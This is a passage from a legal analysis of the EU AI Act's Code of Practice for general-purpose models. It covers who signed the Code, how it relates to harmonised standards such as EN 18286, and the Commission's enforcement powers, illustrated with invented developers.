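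The first argument that Halden can comply without doing everything in the Code rests on the wording. The Commission introduces the gap analysis with "for instance", so Halden could organise its explanation around the four duties in Article 55 instead. Even if Halden does compare itself with the Code, it has to show compliance with the Act, and it may leave a gap open if the Act does not require closing it. The Act also allows "alternative" means of compliance, and that option would be pointless if the only acceptable alternative were to do the same things without signing.

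Halden has a reasonable defence for its entry on evaluators, because recital 114 of the Act accepts internal testing. It has no such defence for its entry on incidents, because establishing a cause can take months, and that delay would be hard to defend even without the Code. The Code therefore strongly influences what Halden must explain, but the Commission still has to judge the explanation against the Act.

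Bertuzzi also reported that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. This is legally wrong, because a company can refuse, and at least one large American company has. But the Commission has openly made refusal less attractive. Before the duties took effect, it warned that companies choosing another route "risk being exposed to more regulatory oversight".

### Who has signed

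In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They included the large American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The others were Cohere, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. The Commission listed xAI separately as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

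The list of signatories has become shorter. Euronews reported 26 full signatories as of 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025), and the European Commission listed 28 in April 2026. By September, eight of those 28, including Accexible, Lawise and Cyber Institute, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. None of the eight is among the leading developers. The Commission does not explain the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have concluded that they did not develop general-purpose models.

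Some companies, including Google, signed with reservations. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, worried about departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, according to The AI Track's *26 Tech Firms Back EU AI Code as Enforcement Begins* (2025).

TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list in September 2026. If they place models on the EU market, they are in the same legal position as a company that has publicly refused to sign, because the Act does not distinguish between refusing and not replying.

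### OpenAI, xAI and Meta

OpenAI, xAI and Meta have made three different choices about the Code, with different consequences:

| | OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapters signed | All three | Safety and Security | None |
| Showing compliance with Article 53 (documentation, copyright) | Can rely on the Code | Needs alternative adequate means | Needs alternative adequate means |
| Showing compliance with Article 55 (systemic risk) | Can rely on the Code | Can rely on the Code | Needs alternative adequate means for any model with systemic risk |
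| Commitments that could reduce a fine | Those it has implemented from any chapter | Those it has implemented from the safety chapter | None under the Code |

In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its work corresponds to the Code. An account like this shows outsiders which internal practice is supposed to meet which commitment, and gives the AI Office something to check. But it is the company's own view, and only someone with access to the company's records and models can tell whether the processes it describes are working.

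xAI announced on 31 July 2025 that it would sign the safety chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It described the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. The Commission responded that xAI would have to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For transparency this should not be very hard, because the Act lists what the documentation must contain, and xAI could even fill in the Code's form without signing the chapter it belongs to. Copyright is harder, because the Act requires a policy but says little about what the policy should contain.

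The Act provides for partial adherence only in Article 56(7), which lets a provider whose models present no systemic risk limit itself to the Article 53 part of a code. It is therefore debatable whether xAI was entitled to choose the other part, and whether the Code is legally one code or three. A court will probably never decide these questions, because the Commission accepts partial signatures and xAI has no reason to complain.

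By September 2026 the Associated Press was calling the company SpaceXAI, in a report about a lawsuit, while the Commission's list still called it xAI. The new name makes no difference if the same legal entity provides the models. If a different entity now places them on the EU market, that entity would be wise to sign again, because the provider bears the Act's duties and gets the benefit of relying on the Code.

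Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It argued that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet) and adds legal uncertainty (Belga News Agency). Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that the Code goes beyond the Act.

The complaint about uncertainty has some basis. The Code's detail mostly makes the law more certain for a company that follows every measure, but a signatory that breaks a commitment cannot be sure how the Commission will respond. Although the breach is not itself an infringement of the Act, it may prompt an investigation that finds one. A company that expects to fall short of several measures might reasonably prefer not to sign, and to argue only about what the Act requires.

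### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The Code's defenders say it helps providers meet their existing obligations "without creating new ones", according to a statement quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025). The deadline for reporting the worst incidents is a fair test of whether the Code adds obligations. Under the Code, a signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires a report "without undue delay" and sets no number of days.

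Suppose a grid operator uses Halden's model to schedule maintenance, the model's mistake wrecks a transformer station, and Halden learns of this on Monday morning. If Halden had signed the Code, reporting the following Monday would miss the Code's deadline. Even though it hasn't signed, it would probably breach the Act, because a week's delay is hard to justify when a first report can be short and incomplete.

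If Halden reports on Thursday because its engineers spent three days confirming that the model was the cause, it would be a day late as a signatory to the Code, with no exception to rely on. Under the Act, it could argue that three days was not an undue delay in the circumstances, and it might well win.

On this measure the Code is therefore stricter than the Act, because it removes an argument that a provider could otherwise make. The difference is small, since most careful companies would report within two days anyway, and the Act already sets a two-day limit for the same kind of incident with high-risk AI systems. The Code also requires signatories to keep incident reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Article 55 requires providers to keep documentation of incidents but does not specify for how long.

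Outside evaluators would have been a better example for Meta, because the Code normally requires them and the Act treats them as optional. Meta is right that signatories promise to do some things the Act does not demand. But the Code creates no legal duty, even to use outside evaluators, and its defenders are right that signatories take on no new obligations that the Commission can enforce with a fine.

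### Time to adjust, new versions and withdrawal

The AI Office was lenient with signatories at the start. In its FAQ, the Commission acknowledged that some measures take time, for example those under the cybersecurity commitment. If a signatory had not implemented everything immediately, the AI Office would "not necessarily" consider its commitments broken. It would treat the company as acting in good faith and help it to catch up.

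The Commission offered this leniency because the Code had only recently been published, in July 2025. A company that signed that summer can hardly rely on this leniency if, in December 2026, it still has no register of the devices holding its model's parameters. It also could not claim a legitimate expectation, because "not necessarily" is far from the precise and unconditional assurance the Court requires.

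In its guidelines, the Commission extended some of the same leniency to companies that had not signed the Code. It invited any provider that expected difficulties to explain how and when it would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk, and said it would take into account that outside evaluators were still developing their methods. It also announced that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines to enforce the rules against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This suggests that a provider that complies by then has little risk of being fined for breaches in the year before, although the duties already applied. The Commission did not say so outright, however, and it might be less lenient with a company that concealed a serious incident during that year.

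The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so by July 2027 if the period runs from publication. It will invite signatories to sign any new version, so a change to the text does not by itself give a company that signed in 2025 new commitments. For the safety chapter, the AI Office can avoid this step by issuing guidance, because that chapter's signatories have accepted that they should read it in line with such guidance. The Commission does not explain what happens to a company that declines a new version. The company could presumably keep following the old one, but might be unable to rely on it if the Commission found that only the new one was adequate.

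A signatory may withdraw at any time. Suppose Brenta's outside evaluators report in August 2027 that its new model gives dangerous help with pathogens. Brenta withdraws from the Code the next day and releases the model on 1 September as planned. It is no longer committed to withholding the model, but it still has to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55, and it now has to prove that it did so by means other than the Code. The Commission can request the evaluators' report whether or not Brenta is a signatory, and the timing of the withdrawal would look bad in an investigation.

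### Could the Code become binding on everyone?

Under Article 56(6) of the original Act, the Commission could directly extend the Code beyond its signatories by approving it through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity" in the EU. Nobody established exactly what "general validity" would have meant. On a mild reading, the Code would have remained one way to demonstrate compliance, with a more formal endorsement. On a strong reading, it would have become the only way, and Meta would have had to follow a text it had refused to sign.

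The AI Omnibus removed this power before the Commission had used it. The EU legislature explained in recital 41 that the Commission should impose harmonised conditions by implementing act only where strictly necessary, and that codes with so little legal effect do not need that kind of approval.

Article 56(9) also lets the Commission adopt common rules by implementing act if nobody could finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. These rules would bind every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not it signed the Code, within the limits of Articles 53 and 55. The Commission would need to consult a committee of member states, so Belgium could raise its copyright demands again. The Omnibus appears to have left this power unchanged, because its list of amendments goes from Article 56(6) straight to Article 57.

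The Commission cannot use this power now, because the experts finished the Code three weeks before the deadline and the Commission found it adequate. It would first have to reverse that finding, for instance after a review showed that the security measures no longer kept up with attackers. A provider could object that Article 56(9) was meant only for a failure in 2025. The wording does not support that objection very well, because it sets a date for finishing a code but none for finding one inadequate. The new Article 56(6) also requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives.

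Declaring the Code inadequate would let the Commission impose common rules that also bind the few companies that stayed out, but it would take the Code away from the 21 companies that rely on it, including most of the best-known developers. The Commission could reduce the disruption by copying most of the Code into the common rules. The companies that had signed voluntarily would then face fines for breaking commitments that carried no penalty when they signed.

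## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

In paragraph 100 of its guidelines, the European Commission calls a code of practice "a temporary tool" that providers can use until harmonised standards are developed and approved. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but following the Code does not create this presumption. As of December 2026, no harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models, and the Commission does not appear to have asked for one.

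### From request to presumption

Since 1985, much of the EU's product legislation has set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. For AI, this work falls to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. They set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for it in June 2021.

So far one AI standard has gone through the whole procedure. It is EN 18286, on quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. The European Commission described most of the steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

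1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the legal provisions they should cover. It sent the first request for AI on 22 May 2023 and replaced it in 2025, after the Act had become law.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft in JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law, but they do not draft or vote.
3. The public can comment on the draft during an "enquiry", and the national bodies vote. The enquiry on EN 18286 ended in January 2026, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July.
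4. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act and its own request.
5. If the text passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, which lawyers call citing the standard. The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The presumption of conformity begins only at the last step, so between July and October a company could obtain EN 18286 and follow it fully without any legal benefit.

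Each standard has an annex, usually called Annex Z, that matches the standard's clauses to the legal provisions they support. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that the presumption of conformity is only as reliable as this annex, because a vague match makes litigation more likely.

For other products, the Commission has often relied on outside consultants to check a standard. For AI, it uses its own staff, who work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting legal requirements. Avoiding interpretation is hard with "adequate" cybersecurity, because deciding which attacker a test assumes means interpreting "adequate".

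### What the presumption does

Article 40 covers general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A model that conforms to cited standards is presumed to meet the Chapter V obligations "to the extent that those standards cover" them. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on standards that this shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

A provider that follows the standard must still comply with Article 55. The Commission can show that the provider breached Article 55 despite following the standard, although it would first have to explain why a standard it had checked and cited was inadequate in that case. It can also show that a provider did not follow the standard, in which case the presumption never arises.

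A standard on adversarial testing would create no presumption of conformity for incident reporting. Even for testing, the presumption would extend only to what the standard's clauses address. If the clauses covered only tests in English and the model gave dangerous answers in Hungarian, the provider would have to show by other means that its testing in Hungarian complied with the Act.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, providers may ignore the standards and interpret the legal text independently. Doing so is not an infringement, but the provider then has to make its own case that it complies.

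If a standard turns out to be poor, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it after it has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

A citation would also affect companies that had signed the Code. Under Articles 53 and 55, providers may rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published". Read literally, this phrase could allow one narrow standard on documentation to end reliance on the whole Code. It makes more sense to apply the phrase to each duty separately, so that a standard on evaluations replaces the Code only for evaluations. "Published" should also mean cited in the Official Journal. If it meant published by CEN and CENELEC, providers would have neither the Code nor a presumption of conformity between publication and citation, a gap that lasted three months for EN 18286.

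### One evaluation, disputed twice

Suppose Brenta, the invented developer, releases its new model in September 2027, and an independent laboratory tests it that winter. The laboratory gives the model better software tools than Brenta's testers did. With them, the model breaks into practice networks that it failed to breach in Brenta's tests. The AI Office suspects that Brenta's evaluation did not reflect the state of the art, which Article 55 requires it to do.

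In the first hypothetical case, the Commission cited a standard for such evaluations before Brenta ran its tests. The standard prescribes 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and a fixed set of tools, and its Annex Z links these clauses to the duty to evaluate. Brenta hands over logs showing that it did all this, so its evaluation is legally presumed to have been adequate.

The laboratory's result does not rebut the presumption by itself, because the laboratory tested later and may have had tools that nobody had in the summer. The Commission would need evidence that careful developers were already using better tools when Brenta ran its tests, and that Brenta's results were unreliable without them. Brenta keeps the presumption if the evidence is evenly balanced.

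If there were no standard, Brenta could rely only on the Code. It would send its Model Report, show that its testers had the 20 business days the Safety and Security chapter treats as appropriate, and argue that their methods matched those of likely attackers. Because no presumption of conformity would apply, the Commission could examine the tools, compare them with what others were using, and conclude that Brenta's were behind the state of the art.

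Brenta's own records now matter much more. If Brenta cannot explain why it chose those tools, that counts against it, because Article 55 leaves it to the provider to demonstrate compliance. Before the Commission fines a company, however, the EU courts generally expect it to prove an infringement, and they give the company the benefit of any doubt. The Commission might therefore be able to require a new evaluation on evidence that would not support a fine.

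| | With a cited standard | With only the Code |
|---|---|---|
| What Brenta has to show | That it followed the standard's clauses | That its evaluation was adequate, with its adherence to the Code as evidence |
| What the Commission has to show | That the evaluation was inadequate even though Brenta followed the standard | For a fine, that the evaluation was inadequate |
| Who loses if nobody can tell whether better tools were in use that summer | The Commission | Probably Brenta if the Commission wants a new evaluation, probably the Commission if it wants a fine |

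For precise measures, the difference is smaller than it looks in the table. For example, the Commission would find it hard to argue after its adequacy assessment that 20 business days were too few. The presumption would help Brenta most with open-ended phrases such as "state of the art".

Those phrases would also be the hardest for a standard to define. Bisconti and Galisai explain that a standard needs stable methods that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results. But the same AI model can give different outputs to the same input, benchmark scores can fall sharply when the data changes slightly, and harmful behaviour may appear only in long interactions with prompts and tools. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, so that laboratories report how much their results vary instead of trying to obtain identical outputs.

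A standard written along those lines might require Brenta to justify its choice of tools and report the variation in its results. If Brenta followed the standard, it would be presumed to have documented its evaluation properly. There could still be a dispute over whether the tools were good enough, much as there can be under the Code.

### Cracked floors and cigarette filters

The Court of Justice has had to decide what legal status a privately written standard has. In the leading case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14, 2016), the floors and ceilings of a Dublin youth centre cracked after the builder used crushed rock containing pyrite, a mineral that can make the ground swell. The builder spent about €1.55 million repairing the damage and sued the supplier. A European standard applied to the rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard.

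The Court held that it could interpret the standard. Private bodies had written it, but the Commission had requested it, monitored the work and published the reference. That publication gave the standard legal effects. A cited standard is therefore part of EU law. If the Commission and Brenta disagreed about what counts as an "attempt" in the imaginary standard, the Court of Justice would have the final say.

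The Court also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court on the builder's claim, which concerned the quality of the goods under Irish contract law. A presumption under the AI Act would probably be just as limited. It would help Brenta in a dispute with the Commission, but a customer could still argue in a national court that Brenta had not supplied the model it promised.

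The judgment also led the Commission to start publishing references to standards in the L series of the Official Journal, which is for legislation. It used to publish them in the C series, whose informative character counted against the notice in *Expedia*.

The standards bodies hold the copyright in cited standards and sell copies. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four standards, mostly on the safety of toys, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission (C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the standards form part of EU law and the rule of law requires free access to the law.

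The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that it must disclose standards once it has cited them, but that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions have no legal effects and remain confidential. On that reading, anyone can now request EN 18286, but the drafts of related standards are still confidential.

*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022) concerned a law that relies on a standard the EU has not officially published. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit, and requires measurement by methods from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A Dutch foundation that works to prevent smoking among young people argued that these methods understate what smokers inhale, because filters have tiny holes that a smoker's lips and fingers partly cover but a measuring machine leaves open.

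The Court upheld the directive but held that the methods could not be enforced against the public at large, because the Official Journal had never published their text. The methods did bind tobacco companies, because those companies could get the official text from the standards bodies.

If there were a standard on AI models, developers would be in the same position as the tobacco companies, except that the directive made the ISO methods compulsory, while following a standard under Article 40 is voluntary. The ruling could matter more to someone the model has harmed. If she sued Brenta and it replied that it had followed a cited standard, she could argue that an unpublished text should not count against her. The Court has not decided whether relying on the presumption of conformity in this way amounts to enforcing the standard against her.

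### No standard for models yet

The current standardisation request, M/613, covers only high-risk AI systems. Its ten areas include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. In the preamble, the European Commission links the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 55 uses some of the same terms, but a developer of a general-purpose model cannot rely on these standards to be presumed to comply with it. For example, a standard on the cybersecurity of a recruitment tool would not cover the parameters of the model inside it.

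Even this work is late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists seven main drafts as they stood in January 2026, when only the one on quality management had reached the enquiry stage. Adam Leon Smith, who co-wrote the paper, has attributed the delays to the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the size and diversity of JTC 21, and requirements in the Act that have no counterpart in existing international work. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

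In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. They can now publish six of the most delayed drafts straight after a positive enquiry vote, and aim to do so by the end of 2026. A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that this could undermine consensus. The European Union cited the delay to the standards in the preamble to the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules.

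CEN-CENELEC's first standard, EN 18286, covers the quality management of companies that provide AI systems. It therefore does not affect the duties in Articles 53 and 55, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) says that it "changes everything".

MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is delaying the launch of technical standards for general-purpose models so that it can test the Code first. CEN and CENELEC can draft standards without a request from the Commission, but these would not be harmonised standards in the legal sense.

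The Commission has good reasons to wait before requesting a standard. Once it has cited one, a provider that runs the prescribed test keeps the presumption, even if the test has long been too easy for the newest models, until the Commission rebuts the presumption or withdraws the reference. The AI Office can revise the Code more easily. But Article 40 also tells the Commission to issue its requests "without undue delay", including requests on the duties in Chapter V "as applicable". The Commission can argue that "as applicable" lets it choose when to issue those requests. A provider that wants legal certainty might answer that the duties have applied since August 2025, and that the Commission should not take years to issue a request when it expects providers to report incidents within days.

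Providers will have to wait a long time for standards. Almost 41 months passed between the first request for AI standards in May 2023 and the first citation in October 2026. At the same pace, a request made in January 2027 would lead to a first citation around the end of May 2030. It could come sooner, because the standards bodies now have shorter procedures and the Act is no longer changing while they work. It could also come later, because the first standard cited was on quality management, a much older subject than testing whether a model will help with a pathogen.

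### Could ISO fill the gap?

ISO and IEC already have AI standards, and CEN can adopt international standards as European ones. JTC 21 is doing this for some supporting documents, including ones on logging and on evaluating systems that process natural language. But an international standard must go through the same request, check and citation before it creates a presumption of conformity, so adopting one would mainly save drafting time.

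An international standard may also be unsuitable for use under the Act. The best-known candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The Commission ruled it unsuitable for quality management under Article 17 because its objective and concept of risk differed fundamentally from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage risk in the ISO sense by insuring itself against lawsuits, without reducing the risk of harm to others. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for Article 17 instead.

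An ISO certificate can still be useful to a model developer. In paragraph 104 of the guidelines, the Commission says that the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented "relevant technical standards" when it assesses cybersecurity, accountability and governance. The Commission prefers cited standards but does not require them. If Halden, the invented company that has not signed the Code, follows a recognised international standard for protecting its servers, it has evidence that its security is adequate. The AI Office can weigh that evidence on its merits.

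### Common specifications

If the standards bodies fail to deliver an adequate standard, Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as common specifications adopted by implementing act. Following them creates the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard.

A provider that does not comply with common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent, which it need not do if it departs from a harmonised standard. Common specifications are adopted through implementing acts, which the Official Journal publishes in full, so the problem in the cigarette case would not arise.

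The Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has first requested a standard and the standardisation bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that does not comply with the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard listed in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time. Unless the Commission requests a standard for general-purpose models, it cannot adopt common specifications for them and would have to use its separate power to adopt common rules under Article 56(9).

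The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications for high-risk systems at that stage, although the conditions for adopting them are easier to meet there than for models. It might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. If it did the same for models, providers would get another text like the guidelines, which would not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who sits on the committee

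Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about how the AI standards were being made. It argued that standards with legal effects on fundamental rights should meet the same transparency requirements as other law, and that a few large companies dominated the drafting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

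The two sides disagree even about who belongs to JTC 21. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that the group counted 143 members, of whom 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. The Commission cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be right if some consultants called themselves independent. Outsiders cannot check, because the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's affiliations without consent. The Commission could not check either. It told the Ombudsman that it held no official statistics and that the committee's platform showed only which national body had appointed each expert.

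In its defence, the Commission argued that turning law into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the result. It pointed to its own seven observers, to the public enquiry and to the right of Parliament and the member states to object. The EU also funds some of the opposition, giving the consumer organisation ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation about €366,000 for their work on standards of every kind. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and an organisation for small businesses convenes the group that wrote EN 18286.

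The committee needs experts from the leading laboratories, because few people elsewhere have tested a frontier model with its safeguards removed, and a committee without such people would write bad tests. This is a reason to give companies a seat, but it does not justify keeping their names secret. The Commission is also correct that drafts are not yet law, but that argument is weakest during drafting, because the committee makes most of its choices before the text becomes law and the public may read it.

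In a decision of 25 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration, according to the case details published with the European Commission's reply (2026). Two days later she still called for more openness, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

A standard for general-purpose models would carry higher stakes than one for quality management, because the committee writing it would have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Under the Code, each signatory decides this alone. Critics can reasonably say that a private committee should not make that decision, but even a committee in which companies held 55% of the seats would give outsiders more influence over it than they have under the Code.

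The committee might also avoid the question. Bisconti and Galisai expect general AI standards to prescribe methods and evidence and to leave thresholds to more specialised texts. A standard for models could specify how to measure the help a model gives without setting a limit on it. That would meet much of the criticism, but the presumption of conformity would then cover only how a provider that followed the standard had measured the risk. The provider would still have to persuade the AI Office that the risk was acceptable.

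## Commission decisions addressed to a single company

A Commission decision addressed to a developer binds that developer, which must act on the decision's interpretation of the AI Act even if that interpretation comes from the guidelines or the Code. The current texts of the relevant powers are in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, on the pages *Article 52*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

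| Power | When the Commission can use it | What the provider must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision on systemic-risk status (Article 52) | A provider contests its model's status, or the Commission finds a model that belongs in the class | Comply with Article 55 | A fine if it infringes the Act |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs documents or answers to assess compliance | Answer in full, within the time set | A fine for silence or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
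| Evaluation (Article 92) | The answers are insufficient, or systemic risks need investigating | Give access to the model | A fine for refusing access |
| Requested measure (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A fine for not carrying out the measure |
| Binding commitments (Article 93) | A provider offers them | Keep them | New proceedings; a separate fine is doubtful |

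### Deciding that a model has systemic risk

According to its guidelines, the Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since 2 August 2025, a year before it received its other powers. It can reject a provider's arguments against systemic-risk status and can designate models itself, including ones the provider never notified it about.

Suppose Brenta, the invented developer, argues that its filters make its new model safe. The Commission states in its guidelines that safeguards cannot take a model out of the systemic-risk class, but this is only the Commission's opinion until it decides Brenta's case. If it rejects Brenta's arguments for that reason, Brenta can no longer act on its own view of the law unless a court annuls the decision. The rejection itself carries no fine, but the Commission can fine Brenta if it then ignores Article 55.

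### Does a "simple request" need an answer?

The letters that the AI Office sent to providers on 24 August 2026 were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. In EU competition cases, and under the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, and the Commission can fine it only for a false or misleading reply. To compel an answer, the Commission has to adopt a formal decision.

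The AI Act has only one kind of information request. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply as well as for a bad answer. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), do not mention simple requests. The companies that received the August letters therefore had to answer them, whatever the title suggested.

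The warning required by Article 91 is a weak basis for reading "shall supply" as optional. A provider could point out that the letter must warn only of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, much like a simple request in competition law. On that reading, however, the Commission could fine a company for an incomplete answer but not for failing to answer, which would be odd.

Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that companies then risk a fine for not replying. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request is enough for a fine. Stan's account is closer to the Act, but Euractiv's may describe what the Commission intends to do in practice. A company that ignored the first letter because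 of the letter's title would at least have an argument against a large fine.

The Commission may ask only for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for further information it needs to assess compliance. In competition cases, the Court of Justice also lets companies refuse to answer questions that would make them admit an infringement, and it would probably protect model providers in the same way. Brenta, for example, would have to hand over its incident logs but could probably refuse to answer a question about why it had broken the law.

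### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to check compliance if the provider's answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It does not need to suspect an infringement to investigate systemic risks.

Under the procedural rules, a Commission decision demanding access to a model must specify the technical means and a time limit. The Commission can demand the model's weights (its parameters), its source code, the servers that host it, and every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests, because a provider that could read the test questions might train its model on them.

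The Commission may appoint outside experts for this work. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement is more concrete than the Code's rule for evaluators that companies hire.

The Commission can also use an evaluation to require a company that refused to sign the Code to do something signatories have committed to do. Under the Safety and Security chapter, signatories commit to giving testers the version of a model with the fewest safeguards. Halden, the invented company outside the Code, made no such commitment, but if the Commission requests that version in its decision, Halden must provide it or risk a fine.

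### Measures up to a recall

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, but the word is misleading, because Article 101 allows a fine for failing to carry them out. The Commission can request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

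The first item leaves out Article 55. If Halden's training summary lacks detail, the Commission can tell it to write a better one under Article 53. If Halden's cybersecurity is too weak, the Commission apparently has to evaluate the model and find a serious risk before it can tell Halden to improve it. The recital on these powers, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces, refers to enforcing "the obligations" without excluding Article 55, but although a recital can help to interpret an article, it cannot add a power that the article lacks.

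The Commission can fine a provider directly for infringing Article 55. If a provider fails to report a serious incident, the Commission can also demand the same facts under Article 91. If the provider tested its model badly, the AI Office can run better tests. Weak security is harder to address, although an evaluation can include access to the servers.

Article 93 doesn't expressly require an evaluation before a recall, even though a recall is the most drastic measure it lists. Whether the Commission can order a recall without one therefore depends on whether the recall is "necessary and appropriate". A recall over a missing document would almost certainly be disproportionate, but if a model had started breaking into hospital computer systems, a recall might be justified before anyone had finished testing it.

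Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under the EU's general rules on market surveillance. The Commission must therefore state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before it acts.

In an emergency, the procedural rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if the provider appears at first sight to have infringed the Act. This power is open to challenge because the Act does not mention interim measures, and the Commission wrote the procedural rules under provisions about how to conduct evaluations and fining proceedings. The Commission can reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model. It can also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation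 then in force did not mention them.

### Commitments that become binding

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion that the AI Office may hold before it requests a measure. The Commission may then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A measure in the Code becomes a legal duty most directly when a company offers to follow it and the Commission makes that offer binding. Suppose the AI Office worries that Halden's internal testers miss dangerous capabilities. Halden offers, in the Code's wording, to have independent outside experts evaluate each new model, and the Commission makes the offer binding. Halden is then legally required to have these evaluations done, which Brenta has only promised to do by signing the Code.

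Whether the Commission could fine Halden for breaking a binding commitment is less clear. EU competition law expressly allows such fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act lists only a failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". The Commission could argue that a commitment becomes such a measure once a decision makes it binding. Halden could answer that it offered the commitment and that nobody requested it. The Commission's safer course is to reopen proceedings, which the procedural rules allow when a provider does not respect its commitments. It could then fine Halden for the original infringement, if it can prove one.

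### What the decision has to rest on

Article 101 allows fines for infringing the Act and for not cooperating when the Commission uses its powers, but not for breaking the guidelines or the Code. The formal finding in a decision must therefore name a provision of the Act, but the Commission can draw on the guidelines and the Code in its reasoning.

Suppose thieves copy the parameters of Brenta's newest model in March and Brenta tells the AI Office in June. A decision could reason as follows:

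1. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay.
2. The theft was a serious incident, because the reporting duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission published this reading in its guidelines.
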